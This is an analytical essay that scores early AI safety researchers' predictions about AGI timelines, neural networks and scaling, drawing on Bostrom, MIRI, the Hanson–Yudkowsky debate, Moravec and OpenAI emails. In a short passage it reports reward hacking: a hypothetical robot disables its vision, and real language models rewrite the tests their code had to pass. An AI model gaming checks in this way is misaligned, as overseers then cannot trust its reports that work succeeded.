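### Bostrom, Karnofsky and MIRI

The other dates on record are later or vaguer. In *Superintelligence*, the best-known book about the danger, Bostrom reported a survey of AI experts he ran with Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, the experts together gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Bostrom leaned later than the experts did. He thought their figures left too little probability for late arrival, and that even a 10% chance of it not arriving by 2100 was too low.

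Bostrom also noted in the book that Go programs were improving by about one dan (a step in the ranking of players) a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Bostrom was only extending a trend, and said so, but his estimate was at least seven years too late.

In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%. Open Philanthropy later restated this as at least 10% by 2036.

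This forecast was meant to justify spending money on the problem, and it was enough for that, but it is hard to grade because "at least 10%" covers everything from 10% to certainty. It is also lower than a crude baseline. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen in *n* years of trying, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers had been working on AI for about sixty years by 2016, so the rule gives 20/81, or about 25%, for the following twenty. That is too generous, because the same rule would have given AI a 50% chance in the field's first year. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, from the same grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving, tries to correct this by choosing more sensible starting probabilities from comparable cases. Still, a forecaster could have reached 10% in 2016 without special insight into AI.

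Many of Karnofsky's contemporaries would have found even that figure high. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, asked fellows of the main American AI society when "superintelligence" would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% said more than twenty-five years and 25% said never. Superintelligence is a higher bar than transformative AI, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The fellows were right about the first ten years, which ended in March 2026. It is too early to judge the answers "more than twenty-five years" and "never", but the fellows who gave them must be less confident now than they were in 2016.

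MIRI published a statement about its staff's views in April 2017. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) contains three claims about dates:

- The researchers had no consensus on how far off AGI was.
- Their combined estimate gave "medium-to-high probability" to there being no AGI by, for example, 2035.
- On average they gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier.

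MIRI made the shift because AI was attracting more money and talent, leading laboratories now named AGI as their goal, their work was showing signs of profit, and AlphaGo had succeeded without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI was less impressed by AlphaGo's design than by how few obstacles existing techniques had met on such a hard game. It therefore lowered its estimate of how many new ideas AI would need to match people at other tasks, and so put more weight on scenarios in which AGI resembles the machine learning of the time.

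This shift was in the right direction, but we can't score it. If "medium-to-high" means anything from 50% to 80%, the staff gave AGI before 2035 a probability between 20% and 50%, so neither outcome would clearly prove them wrong. In the same document, Soares did use numbers to predict MIRI's own research progress, rating how much he expected in each of five areas on a scale from 1 to 5. He also listed the ten predictions of this kind from the previous two years beside MIRI's own grades for what it had achieved. Five were exactly right, and the average error was one point.

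### Yudkowsky's argument that nobody could know

In October 2017, Yudkowsky turned his reluctance to give dates into a general argument in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish, and much less because they doubt there is a fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He predicted that there would be signs of AGI that people could argue about, as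 with smoke, but no equivalent of a fire alarm.

Yudkowsky argues for this mostly from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people make such estimates because they can't see how to do something, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He also argues that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, while most of us judge by what we know ourselves. And researchers judge how hard a problem is by how hard it would be with today's tools, although in machine learning a graduate student could often do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years before.

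He concluded that confident predictions, including his own, are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. MIRI's newsletter highlighted a passage where he expects this uncertainty to last almost until AGI arrives.

Yudkowsky had also tested a panel of famous AI researchers at a conference, where they had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where the best recent result had been between 50% and 60%.

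A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Guessing gets half of them right. Yudkowsky wrote that within months of the panel, AI systems made a surprising advance, getting as many as 70% right, and that the person who had answered might be getting nervous.

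The two-year period ended around the beginning of 2019. GPT-2 scored about 71% that February. Later in 2019, language models that researchers had trained further on similar problems passed 90%. So the prediction was right, but it would have been wrong if the deadline had been about a year later. The dishwasher answer seems to have been right too.

The experts therefore did better than the story suggests. When pressed to be specific, they were suitably cautious and correct. But Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing the confidence they had shown a few minutes earlier, and I think the language example supports that criticism. Anyone who could only just rule out a solution to a test of common sense by 2019 had little basis for ruling out AGI for decades.

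A forecaster can be unsure about the next two years and still know something useful about the next twenty. Someone who can't guess which test AI will pass next may still know roughly how fast computing power is growing, and Legg's forecast relied on this kind of knowledge. Yudkowsky would reply that anyone who can rule out AGI for ten years should be able to name lesser feats that AI won't achieve in two. That is a good argument against people who were sure AGI was far away, but a weaker one against Legg's forecast, which gave an interval eighteen years wide.

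Recent experience supports Yudkowsky's view that short-range forecasting is hard. Looking back over the eighteen months to October 2026, Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were only a little too optimistic. These results fit Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed people, though they also show that some people could predict progress over this period.

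The essay was less accurate about what the signs of approaching AGI would be. Yudkowsky listed an AI that seems smart in conversation as one of the things that would finally convince leading scientists, and he treated such an AI as already an AGI. ChatGPT could hold a sensible conversation in 2022, and few people called it an AGI. The following May, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If Legg's current estimate is about right, worrying in public became respectable years before AGI will arrive. However, there is still no agreement on how far away AGI is, as the essay's central prediction held.

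### Scoring the dates that are still open

AGI has not arrived by most definitions, but we can already work out how much each forecaster could gain or lose when the forecasts are scored. To score Legg's forecast of a 50% chance by 2028, we need a baseline from the same period. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040 that AI would pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. A straight line between those two points gives 26% by 2028. The same method gives 23% by 2028 for Müller and Bostrom's experts.

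| Forecast | Chance by 2028 | Log score if human-level AI arrives by then (bits) | Log score if it does not (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AGI-09 attendees, 2009 | 26% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Müller and Bostrom's experts, 2012–13 | 23% | 2.1 | 0.4 |

These figures are rough, since the line is only a guess at what people believed about the years in between, and passing a Turing test may be easier than matching people at everything. Even so, whether human-level AI arrives by 2028 will be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. The likelihood ratio will favour Legg over the conference attendees by about 2 to 1 if it does, and the attendees over Legg by about 1.5 to 1 if it doesn't. Even if we treat Legg's current 65% as the true chance, his expected gain over the attendees is only about 0.4 bits.

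Kurzweil deserves more credit for keeping to his date while opinion moved towards it. According to Timelines Wiki, Bill Gates said in June 2016 that human-level AI would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil claimed. Kurzweil's usual date was 2029, so Gates's estimate implied the 2080s or later.

It is harder to credit early safety researchers as a group. Yudkowsky's dates were wrong and he stopped giving them, Bostrom leaned toward later dates than the experts he surveyed, Karnofsky gave only a low minimum probability, and MIRI's staff disagreed with one another. Legg took his reasoning from Kurzweil, who is known mainly as an optimist about technology. Legg's date was also not unusual among people who wanted to build AGI. At another AGI conference, in 2011, nearly half of the 60 people who answered a survey expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% thought it would be good for humanity.

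## Checking the method: did they expect neural networks and more computing power?

Legg expected computing power to come first, followed by algorithms that could use it. Few of the other early safety researchers left such a clear statement about method, but Yudkowsky took positions on several related questions in his debate with Robin Hanson. The debate began in late 2008 as a series of blog posts, continued in person in 2011, and ended with a technical report by Yudkowsky in 2013. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints all of this along with some of their comments on each other's posts, so there is a record of what each man said at the time.

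Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how people would build AI, as well as how suddenly it would take off. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn grades seven of their disagreements about how it would be built. Hanson thought machine intelligence was important but Yudkowsky's alarm was excessive, so a grade in Hanson's favor usually counts against the foresight of the researchers who worried.

| Question | 1a3orn's verdict in 2023 | Effect of evidence since then |
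|---|---|---|
| Is hand-coded knowledge a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky right (no) | Strengthens the verdict |
| Will AI come before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky right (yes), a small point | Strengthens the verdict |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson right (yes) | Splits the point |
| Will improvements spread between projects? | Hanson right (yes) | Strengthens the verdict |
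| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Hanson right (no) | Mostly supports the verdict |
| Can the right design do without human knowledge? | Hard to call | Leans to Hanson, less than in 2023 |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Hard to call | Still hard to call |

### Hand-coded knowledge and copied brains

Hanson respected Cyc, the database of hand-entered facts, because of the experience of its creator, Douglas Lenat. An earlier program of Lenat's, Eurisko, had improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and Hanson found this plausible. If knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought, Hanson wrote, anyone running a serious AI project would want to import Cyc's.

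Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in its code with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. He thought the program Cyc would be left with a little counting and logic, because only its human readers connected the word "engineer" with engineers.

Hanson also predicted in a comment that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. 1a3orn does not grade this prediction, but the reverse happened, with language models learning from books and web pages. These models also pass a version of Yudkowsky's test, since each token reaches the network as an arbitrary number, and training would work just as well if the numbers were shuffled beforehand. By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

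The closest hand-coded knowledge has come to success is Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. People wrote much of it line by line, and AI systems build on it. Alpöge's proof uses its statement of the Riemann hypothesis. But Yudkowsky had made an exception for mathematics, the one subject on which he thought Cyc might contain some knowledge.

A whole-brain emulation would be a detailed scan of a human brain running as a program. Hanson thought emulations slightly more likely than hand-written AI to come first, and later wrote a book about a world full of them. Yudkowsky expected AI first but was vague about when. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay from Astral Codex Ten, argues that Hanson's position has become less relevant because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation.

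The gap has since widened. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is still some way from a working copy. But 1a3orn is right to count this as a small point. Hanson gave AI nearly an even chance of coming first, so even someone certain of it would have given it only a little more than twice the probability he did.

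### Sharing between AIs

Both men cared about whether AIs can easily share what they have learned, because that affects whether one AI project can get far ahead of the rest. If sharing is easy, the projects will tend to advance together.

Yudkowsky thought it would be hard for AIs to trade knowledge. At AGI conferences he had seen so many different designs that he could not imagine passing knowledge between any two of them. He expected trouble even between AIs of the same design. If two of them each form their own concept of an apple when they first see one, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". He also thought that as AIs grew more sophisticated, sharing would get harder before it got easier.

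Hanson replied that nearly every technology starts out in many different forms and then settles on one. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once AI settled too, he argued, developers would share standards and content as other software companies do.

1a3orn calls Hanson the clear winner. Most of the field now uses neural networks, and much of it uses transformers. Engineers routinely adapt networks trained for one purpose to another, and can attach a language model to a network that processes images. They can also average the parameters of two image generators that started from the same network and get a sensible mixture of both.

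Readers disputed this verdict most. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* had expected the opposite, and another said that companies mostly throw their old systems away and retrain from scratch, which would have surprised Hanson more than Yudkowsky. A third found more examples of averaging, including some with language models, but the commenters agreed that it usually requires networks with a common starting point. There is no simple way to copy a fact from one language model to another.

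However, knowledge can pass from one model to another indirectly, if the second is trained on text that the first has written. Hobbyists were already doing this with GPT-4's answers in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models, including versions of Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 answers from its own systems, and they became much better at mathematics. The knowledge passed easily between different designs, but in the form of text.

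An experiment from later that year supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but the effect generally disappeared if the two models had different starting points. Models with different starting points therefore seem to represent information differently. It seems fairer to split the point than to give it all to Hanson, since he was right that designs would converge and that this would make sharing easy, while Yudkowsky was right that AIs would have trouble reading each other's thoughts directly.

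Yudkowsky's prediction about sharing improvements was similar. He wrote that it is much easier to modify your own mind than to sell the modification to a friend who runs on different code. But his prediction depended on AI projects continuing to have incompatible designs, as they had in 2008. In that case, he wrote, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put". By 2011 he was a little less sure, because chess programmers had borrowed one another's techniques.

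The condition turned out to be false. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text, so improvements spread quickly, and 1a3orn concludes without qualification that Hanson was right on this point. One commenter thought 1a3orn had misread Yudkowsky here. The original passage is indeed about an AI rewriting itself, and its claim has not yet been properly tested on AIs that do this without human engineers.

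Even secrecy has not kept improvements within one company for long. OpenAI did not explain how it trained its reasoning model o1, but DeepSeek published a working method four months after o1's release.

### Algorithms against compute

Yudkowsky thought a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps one from 1996. He thought a superintelligent designer could build one that needed less computing power. In 2013 he still expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", though he could not rule out a large agency using enormous amounts of hardware from the start.

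He argued for this largely from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, but people can do vastly more than chimpanzees. He concluded that most of the difference comes from the brain's algorithms. He reasoned that natural selection had found those algorithms by blind search, with no sign of diminishing returns up to the human level, so an intelligent designer should be able to go further and faster.

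Hanson said less about compute, but what he said was close to what happened. In his summary of the 2011 debate, he wrote that AI succeeds when falling hardware costs let people "implement old methods more vigorously", and that new designs deserved little credit for recent successes. He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources.

The following year a neural network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Its basic method was decades old. 1a3orn thinks the biggest change was that its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. From then until 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months, growing about 65,000-fold over eight years. This would have greatly surprised anyone who believed Yudkowsky. 1a3orn gives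 Hanson the point and thinks it should count for somewhat more than the one about Cyc.

Several commenters defended Yudkowsky. One thought that sending the transformer paper and a few others back to 2008 would do more good than sending modern chips, because nobody had much use for extra compute until they had algorithms that could exploit it. Another pointed out that running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, and that a laptop could already run a decent language model. 1a3orn answered that laptop-sized models were much worse than the best ones and could not go on learning, so running one on a 2023 computer was weak evidence that a 2008 computer could run a human-level mind.

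A good desktop in 2008 could do perhaps 5 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken about 200,000 years.

This doesn't prove that no algorithm could produce a human-level mind on such a machine. Yudkowsky has since said that the field uses so much compute because its researchers have limited abilities, and it would be hard to show by experiment that he is wrong. But he also forecast what people would actually do, and that forecast was wrong. The best later evidence suggests that algorithms were important too. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language about every eight months since 2012, and that growth in compute had contributed even more.

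### Human knowledge and AlphaGo Zero

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would need of what people have already worked out. In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that if some humans were given a better brain design and left alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have a million years of accumulated culture. Yudkowsky argued that humans had overtaken other animals, many of which had a head start of millions of years, because of a better brain design. He expected the right AI to overtake humans for the same reason.

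In October 2017 DeepMind published a result that looked like a direct test. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human games of Go, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random moves. It played against itself, trained a network to predict the winner and the best moves, and used the improved network to play better games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

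Yudkowsky argued that the result supported his side. He said that people had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without using any of it. His view had been that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed game in which a program can generate all the experience it needs, and answered that people had still taken centuries to learn to play it. He said that if Hanson's side now wanted to argue that the real world was different, they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

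Hanson thought the Go result was very weak evidence. He had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much human knowledge, and a program that plays only Go is about as narrow as a tool can be. This seems a fair reply, but it also means that the absence of such results would not have supported his view.

1a3orn contrasts AlphaGo Zero with later game-playing programs, saying that neither DeepMind's StarCraft II program nor OpenAI's Dota 2 program could learn without starting from human games. This is right about StarCraft but seems wrong about Dota. OpenAI reported that its system learned by playing itself, with no human games, although programmers designed its rewards and scripted some of its choices.

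Language models are much better evidence because they are far more general than any game-playing program and learn from vast amounts of human writing. 1a3orn thinks this may favour Hanson, but finds the original statements too vague for either man to claim victory. One commenter would have declared Hanson the winner, arguing that the most useful systems relied on imitating experts and mostly did not produce new knowledge.

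1a3orn leaves out an exchange from December 2008 that makes it harder to give Hanson full credit. Hanson wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to think one could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Someone who took this literally would have been astonished by GPT-3, a fairly simple design trained mostly on raw text. When Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data, Hanson explained that babies also have built-in expectations about which patterns to look for, and that parents direct their attention and tell them things. An AI, he wrote, would need some way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

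Training on the written record is such a way, so Hanson was right about the ingredient but wrong about how much preparation it would need. Yudkowsky expected an AI to have less built in than a baby does, but he thought its makers would have to include Bayes' rule, causal graphs and the basic rules of logic, at least as procedures the program followed. Nobody wrote causal graphs or rules of logic into GPT-3, which learned whatever it had of them from its training text.

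Reasoning models have since moved the evidence some way toward Yudkowsky, because they also learn from practice, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. The 2023 commenter's remark about new knowledge is also out of date, because language models have now helped to find new mathematical results. However, reasoning models learn from human writing before they practise, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. Hanson's emphasis on inherited knowledge still looks like the better guide to how people would build general systems.

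### A few insights or many

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from human level, and that perhaps only one or two of them would be very important. Hanson thought most tools needed thousands of small insights. Putting numbers on Yudkowsky's view, he calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million. He said this would still be nowhere near enough, and asked what evidence there was that so many powerful insights could be found one after another.

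1a3orn leaned towards Hanson if the question is about the kind of work involved, and cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the idea behind the transformer was very simple and that the main difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 appeared to be more compute and the engineering to use it. The commenter expected somebody to match GPT-4 within two or three years, using simple code and at most two new ideas.

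Matching GPT-4 took less than two years, but it is harder to count the ideas involved. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. Its report describes a more efficient form of attention, a large set of specialist sub-networks of which only a few run at a time, training to predict several tokens ahead, and arithmetic at lower precision. This collection of separate improvements seems to fit Hanson's view. But the training method behind reasoning models is a single idea that can be stated in one sentence, and it made a large difference. Neither man said how big an idea had to be to count as an insight, so there is no good way to decide who was right on this point.

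### What Yudkowsky thought of neural networks

None of the seven questions is directly about neural networks, a serious gap when grading who foresaw modern AI. One reviewer of 1a3orn's post thought Yudkowsky had done better in the debate overall, but listed his dismissal of simple, scaled-up networks among his few major mistakes.

In one of his earliest statements, a mailing list message titled *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) called both leading approaches of the time "flat wrong." Classical AI manipulates symbols according to rules, and connectionism is the older name for building intelligence out of neural networks. He added that "Thought has to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK."

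Four years later, Yudkowsky (2002) set out an elaborate design of his own in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He described a mind as a complex system of specialized, interdependent processes on five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A transformer is close to the opposite, because it repeats much the same layer dozens of times and training determines what each layer does.

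By 2008 he was more careful. He wrote a clear explanation of backpropagation, which works out how each parameter in a network contributes to the network's error, and said that it worked well on a wide class of problems. He mainly objected to marketing that presented neural networks as a revolutionary alternative to logic, when both were just techniques with particular uses. He remarked that networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but said that this alone proved nothing. He also praised a walking robot with a network of about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, because its builders knew exactly how it worked.

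That December he listed five proposals that let people believe they could build an AI without understanding intelligence:

- Buy a supercomputer as powerful as the human brain, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
- Wait for the Internet to become so complex that intelligence emerges from it.
- Program in a huge number of common-sense facts.
- Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
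- Evolve an AI, using a truly enormous amount of computing power.

The supercomputer proposal roughly describes what AI companies went on to do. Yudkowsky said that scanning a brain and evolving an AI would both work eventually, given enough time and resources. He did not say the same about neural networks on a supercomputer, the Internet waking up by itself, or the approach behind Cyc, though he also did not say outright that the supercomputer proposal would fail.

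Some readers conclude from passages like these that Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to work. One critic collected several and asked which of them someone who expected the modern revolution in neural networks would have written. In one, Yudkowsky imagines a researcher who has built a large network and waits for intelligence to emerge, "And nothing happens. Why should it?" In another, he says artificial networks resemble biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

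Gwern Branwen gave a different account in a 2023 comment, saying that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks can work and objected chiefly that nobody could see inside them well enough to trust them with great power. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky misjudged only the timing, as did Gwern and nearly everyone else on the same websites. Gwern also recalls that neural networks were unimpressive in 2008, when even Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their loudest promoters, had little better to show than a win in a handwritten digit recognition contest.

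Good evidence supports Gwern's account of the objection. In the conversation that opens the December post, Yudkowsky tells an enthusiast for neural networks that not knowing how your AI works "is not good. It is bad." He adds that, for all its builder knew, the AI might go out and slaughter orphans. In a book chapter published the same year, he called neural networks opaque and described a "nightmare scenario" in which the field's most powerful techniques could produce a dangerous AI but could not help build a safe one. Many safety researchers would say this is roughly the current situation.

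But the two readings concern different questions. Yudkowsky seems to have thought both that neural networks were dangerous because they were opaque and that they were unlikely to work soon. He deserves credit for the warning, but never having denied that they could work is far from expecting them to, and Gwern concedes this by not defending the timing. AlexNet came only four years after the December post. Anyone who followed Yudkowsky's 2008 advice about where to look for progress would have looked in the wrong place, though most AI researchers would have given similar advice.

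One defender suggests that even if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks, he would probably have kept quiet for fear of encouraging people to build them. We can't give him credit for this. He could have published the prediction in coded form and revealed the key later. Someone who wants to avoid drawing attention to a technology can also choose not to write about it.

One forum user also recalled Yudkowsky saying in a Facebook group in 2015 or 2016 that deep learning was not the main road to AGI and that symbolic methods were more likely to get there. When somebody asked for the original post, nobody in the thread supplied it. If he said this, it would be more damaging than anything from 2008, because by 2015 deep learning was already beating other methods at recognizing images and speech. But it fits badly with his 2008 statement that old-fashioned symbolic AI would not produce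 general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon. He may have changed his mind, but the claim is unconfirmed and should not count against him unless the post turns up.

### Moravec and the hardware argument

A few people did stress hardware. The best known is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who set out his argument most fully in 1998. He started with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job engineers understood best. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. If the trend of the time continued, cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

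Moravec also attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Computers had improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but researchers had mostly used the gains to buy cheaper machines, not faster ones, so the power available to a typical AI program had stayed at around a million instructions a second. He expected AI to improve along with that power once it began to grow.

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky explicitly rejected this kind of reasoning. He guessed that a 1996 desktop might be enough, which implies a requirement about a million times lower than Moravec's. Moravec's figure has proved much more useful. By 2022, a single high-end gaming graphics card could do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and language models could hold a conversation.

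The match is partly luck, because Moravec was estimating the computing power needed to run a mind and paid little attention to the computation needed to train one. A machine with his 10¹⁴ operations a second would have needed about a hundred years to train GPT-3. The world's fastest supercomputer passed that speed in 2005, and no AI remotely like a human mind followed. He was also too optimistic about robots, expecting machines with roughly the abilities of a lizard to be dusting homes and taking out the garbage by 2010. He said much less about which programs would run on this hardware than about when it would arrive.

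Hardly anyone in AI acted on the argument, and Gwern offers an explanation in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. Neural networks improve more than rival methods as compute grows, so they compare worst when compute is scarce. On a small computer, researchers get better results by building in human knowledge of the problem. Funding and talent therefore go to methods that will later fall behind. Researchers could have built impressive networks on the supercomputers of earlier decades if they had known the right techniques, but finding those techniques took many failed attempts, and nobody would pay for that many on a supercomputer. The attempts became affordable only when a single graphics chip was enough to run them, and by then there was so much spare hardware that progress looked sudden.

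If this is right, Aaronson exaggerates only slightly when he complains that no principle would have led anyone to expect neural networks to succeed. Gwern admits to having ignored them too, despite usually taking trends on graphs seriously, and cannot name a graph of their performance that should have changed anyone's mind at the time. Moravec's graph showed only the price of computing. To predict the success of neural networks from it, a forecaster also had to believe, on very little evidence, that learning methods would keep improving with scale.

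Legg, an early safety researcher, was among the few who believed something like this. Moravec was not a safety researcher, and he looked forward to robots succeeding humanity and thought of them as our children.

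## Checking the GPT series, and allowing for forecasters who built it

Someone who expected computing power to drive AI forward could still have been wrong about how to use it. In 2016 the obvious uses were robots and game-playing programs. To foresee the GPT series, a forecaster had to expect that a network trained only to predict text would pick up many other skills as it grew. This is one version of the scaling hypothesis, the claim that known kinds of neural network become much more capable mainly by using more compute, data and parameters. A prediction counts for less the more GPT models had already been announced when it was made. OpenAI announced the first GPT in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

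### The idea before the first GPT

In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated from their mistakes that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character. Simple statistical programs needed more bits than people did, and some researchers suspected that this was because the programs lacked information about the world. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern quotes a 2011 paper in which Ronan Collobert and colleagues asked whether a network could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing a gap of 0.2 bits.

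The same year, Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, trained a network with James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton to predict text one character at a time. They wrote that a network with billions of connections might do even better by brute force alone. Neither paper gave a date or specified which abilities would appear, and neither came from people who were then warning of catastrophe.

Other people had the idea but didn't act on it. Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that somebody could now build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason. He published this recollection in 2023, so it can't count as a forecast. It does suggest that the idea was not hard to think of, although few people had enough confidence in it to spend money on it.

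### What safety researchers published in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, June 2016) described five ways a learning system could cause accidents, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it, switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies.

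The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The paper concentrates on systems like this and on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. Amodei and colleagues said that other kinds of AI were possible and would probably have similar problems. But they expected the danger to grow as systems took direct control of things like industrial machinery, and thought that systems which only make recommendations to people, "such as speech systems", had relatively limited potential for harm. The paper gave readers no reason to expect that the most important AI of the next few years would be a program that writes text.

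The paper predicted the problems better than it predicted the kind of machine that would have them. Engineers have since caught language models rewriting the tests that their code was supposed to pass, which is the same problem as the robot switching off its vision.

That November, Christiano published an essay about what he called "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, because over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required understanding how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years (2026 to 2036).

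Christiano used the estimate to set priorities. Researchers could already write code that might become a prosaic AGI given enough computing power, so they could start studying how to make it safe. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought this kind of AI was probably impossible to make safe, and that the field first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that nobody had shown it was impossible, and that if it was, the world needed to know.

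This essay probably comes closer to what happened than anything else early safety researchers published before GPT-2. But "more than 10%" is another minimum that is hard to score, and the essay doesn't mention text. Christiano thought a superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because other methods would need new ideas to get past human level. This looked wrong for several years, as the GPT models improved by imitating human writing. It has looked much better since 2024, when reinforcement learning produced the first reasoning models.

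### What OpenAI's leaders expected in private

People inside OpenAI had more specific expectations, but the public learned of them years later, when OpenAI (2024) published several of Sutskever's emails during a lawsuit with its co-founder Elon Musk. Sutskever only loosely counts as an early safety researcher, since he mainly built AI and did not lead a safety team until 2023. But he is often named among the few who foresaw scaling, and the emails show when he changed his mind.

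In February 2016 he told Musk, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas." He wrote that large computer clusters helped but mattered less. By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wrote that neural networks had been "right all along" and had only needed modern hardware.

But he did not expect AGI to come from text. He thought several key ideas were still missing, and expected to find the right algorithm by letting AI agents compete in a simulated world. That spring he had co-written a paper on a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, which had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones without being taught to. The July email does not mention the paper.

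The email also contains four forecasts for the next three years:

| Sutskever's forecast for July 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | Not close. OpenAI's robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube by October 2019, but it usually failed on the hardest scrambles |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | Not by 2020, but it had by 2026 |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | Not by 2020. AI reached the top of the leading contests in 2025 |
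| Convincing chatbots, though none that pass a Turing test | Roughly right, if GPT-3 counts |

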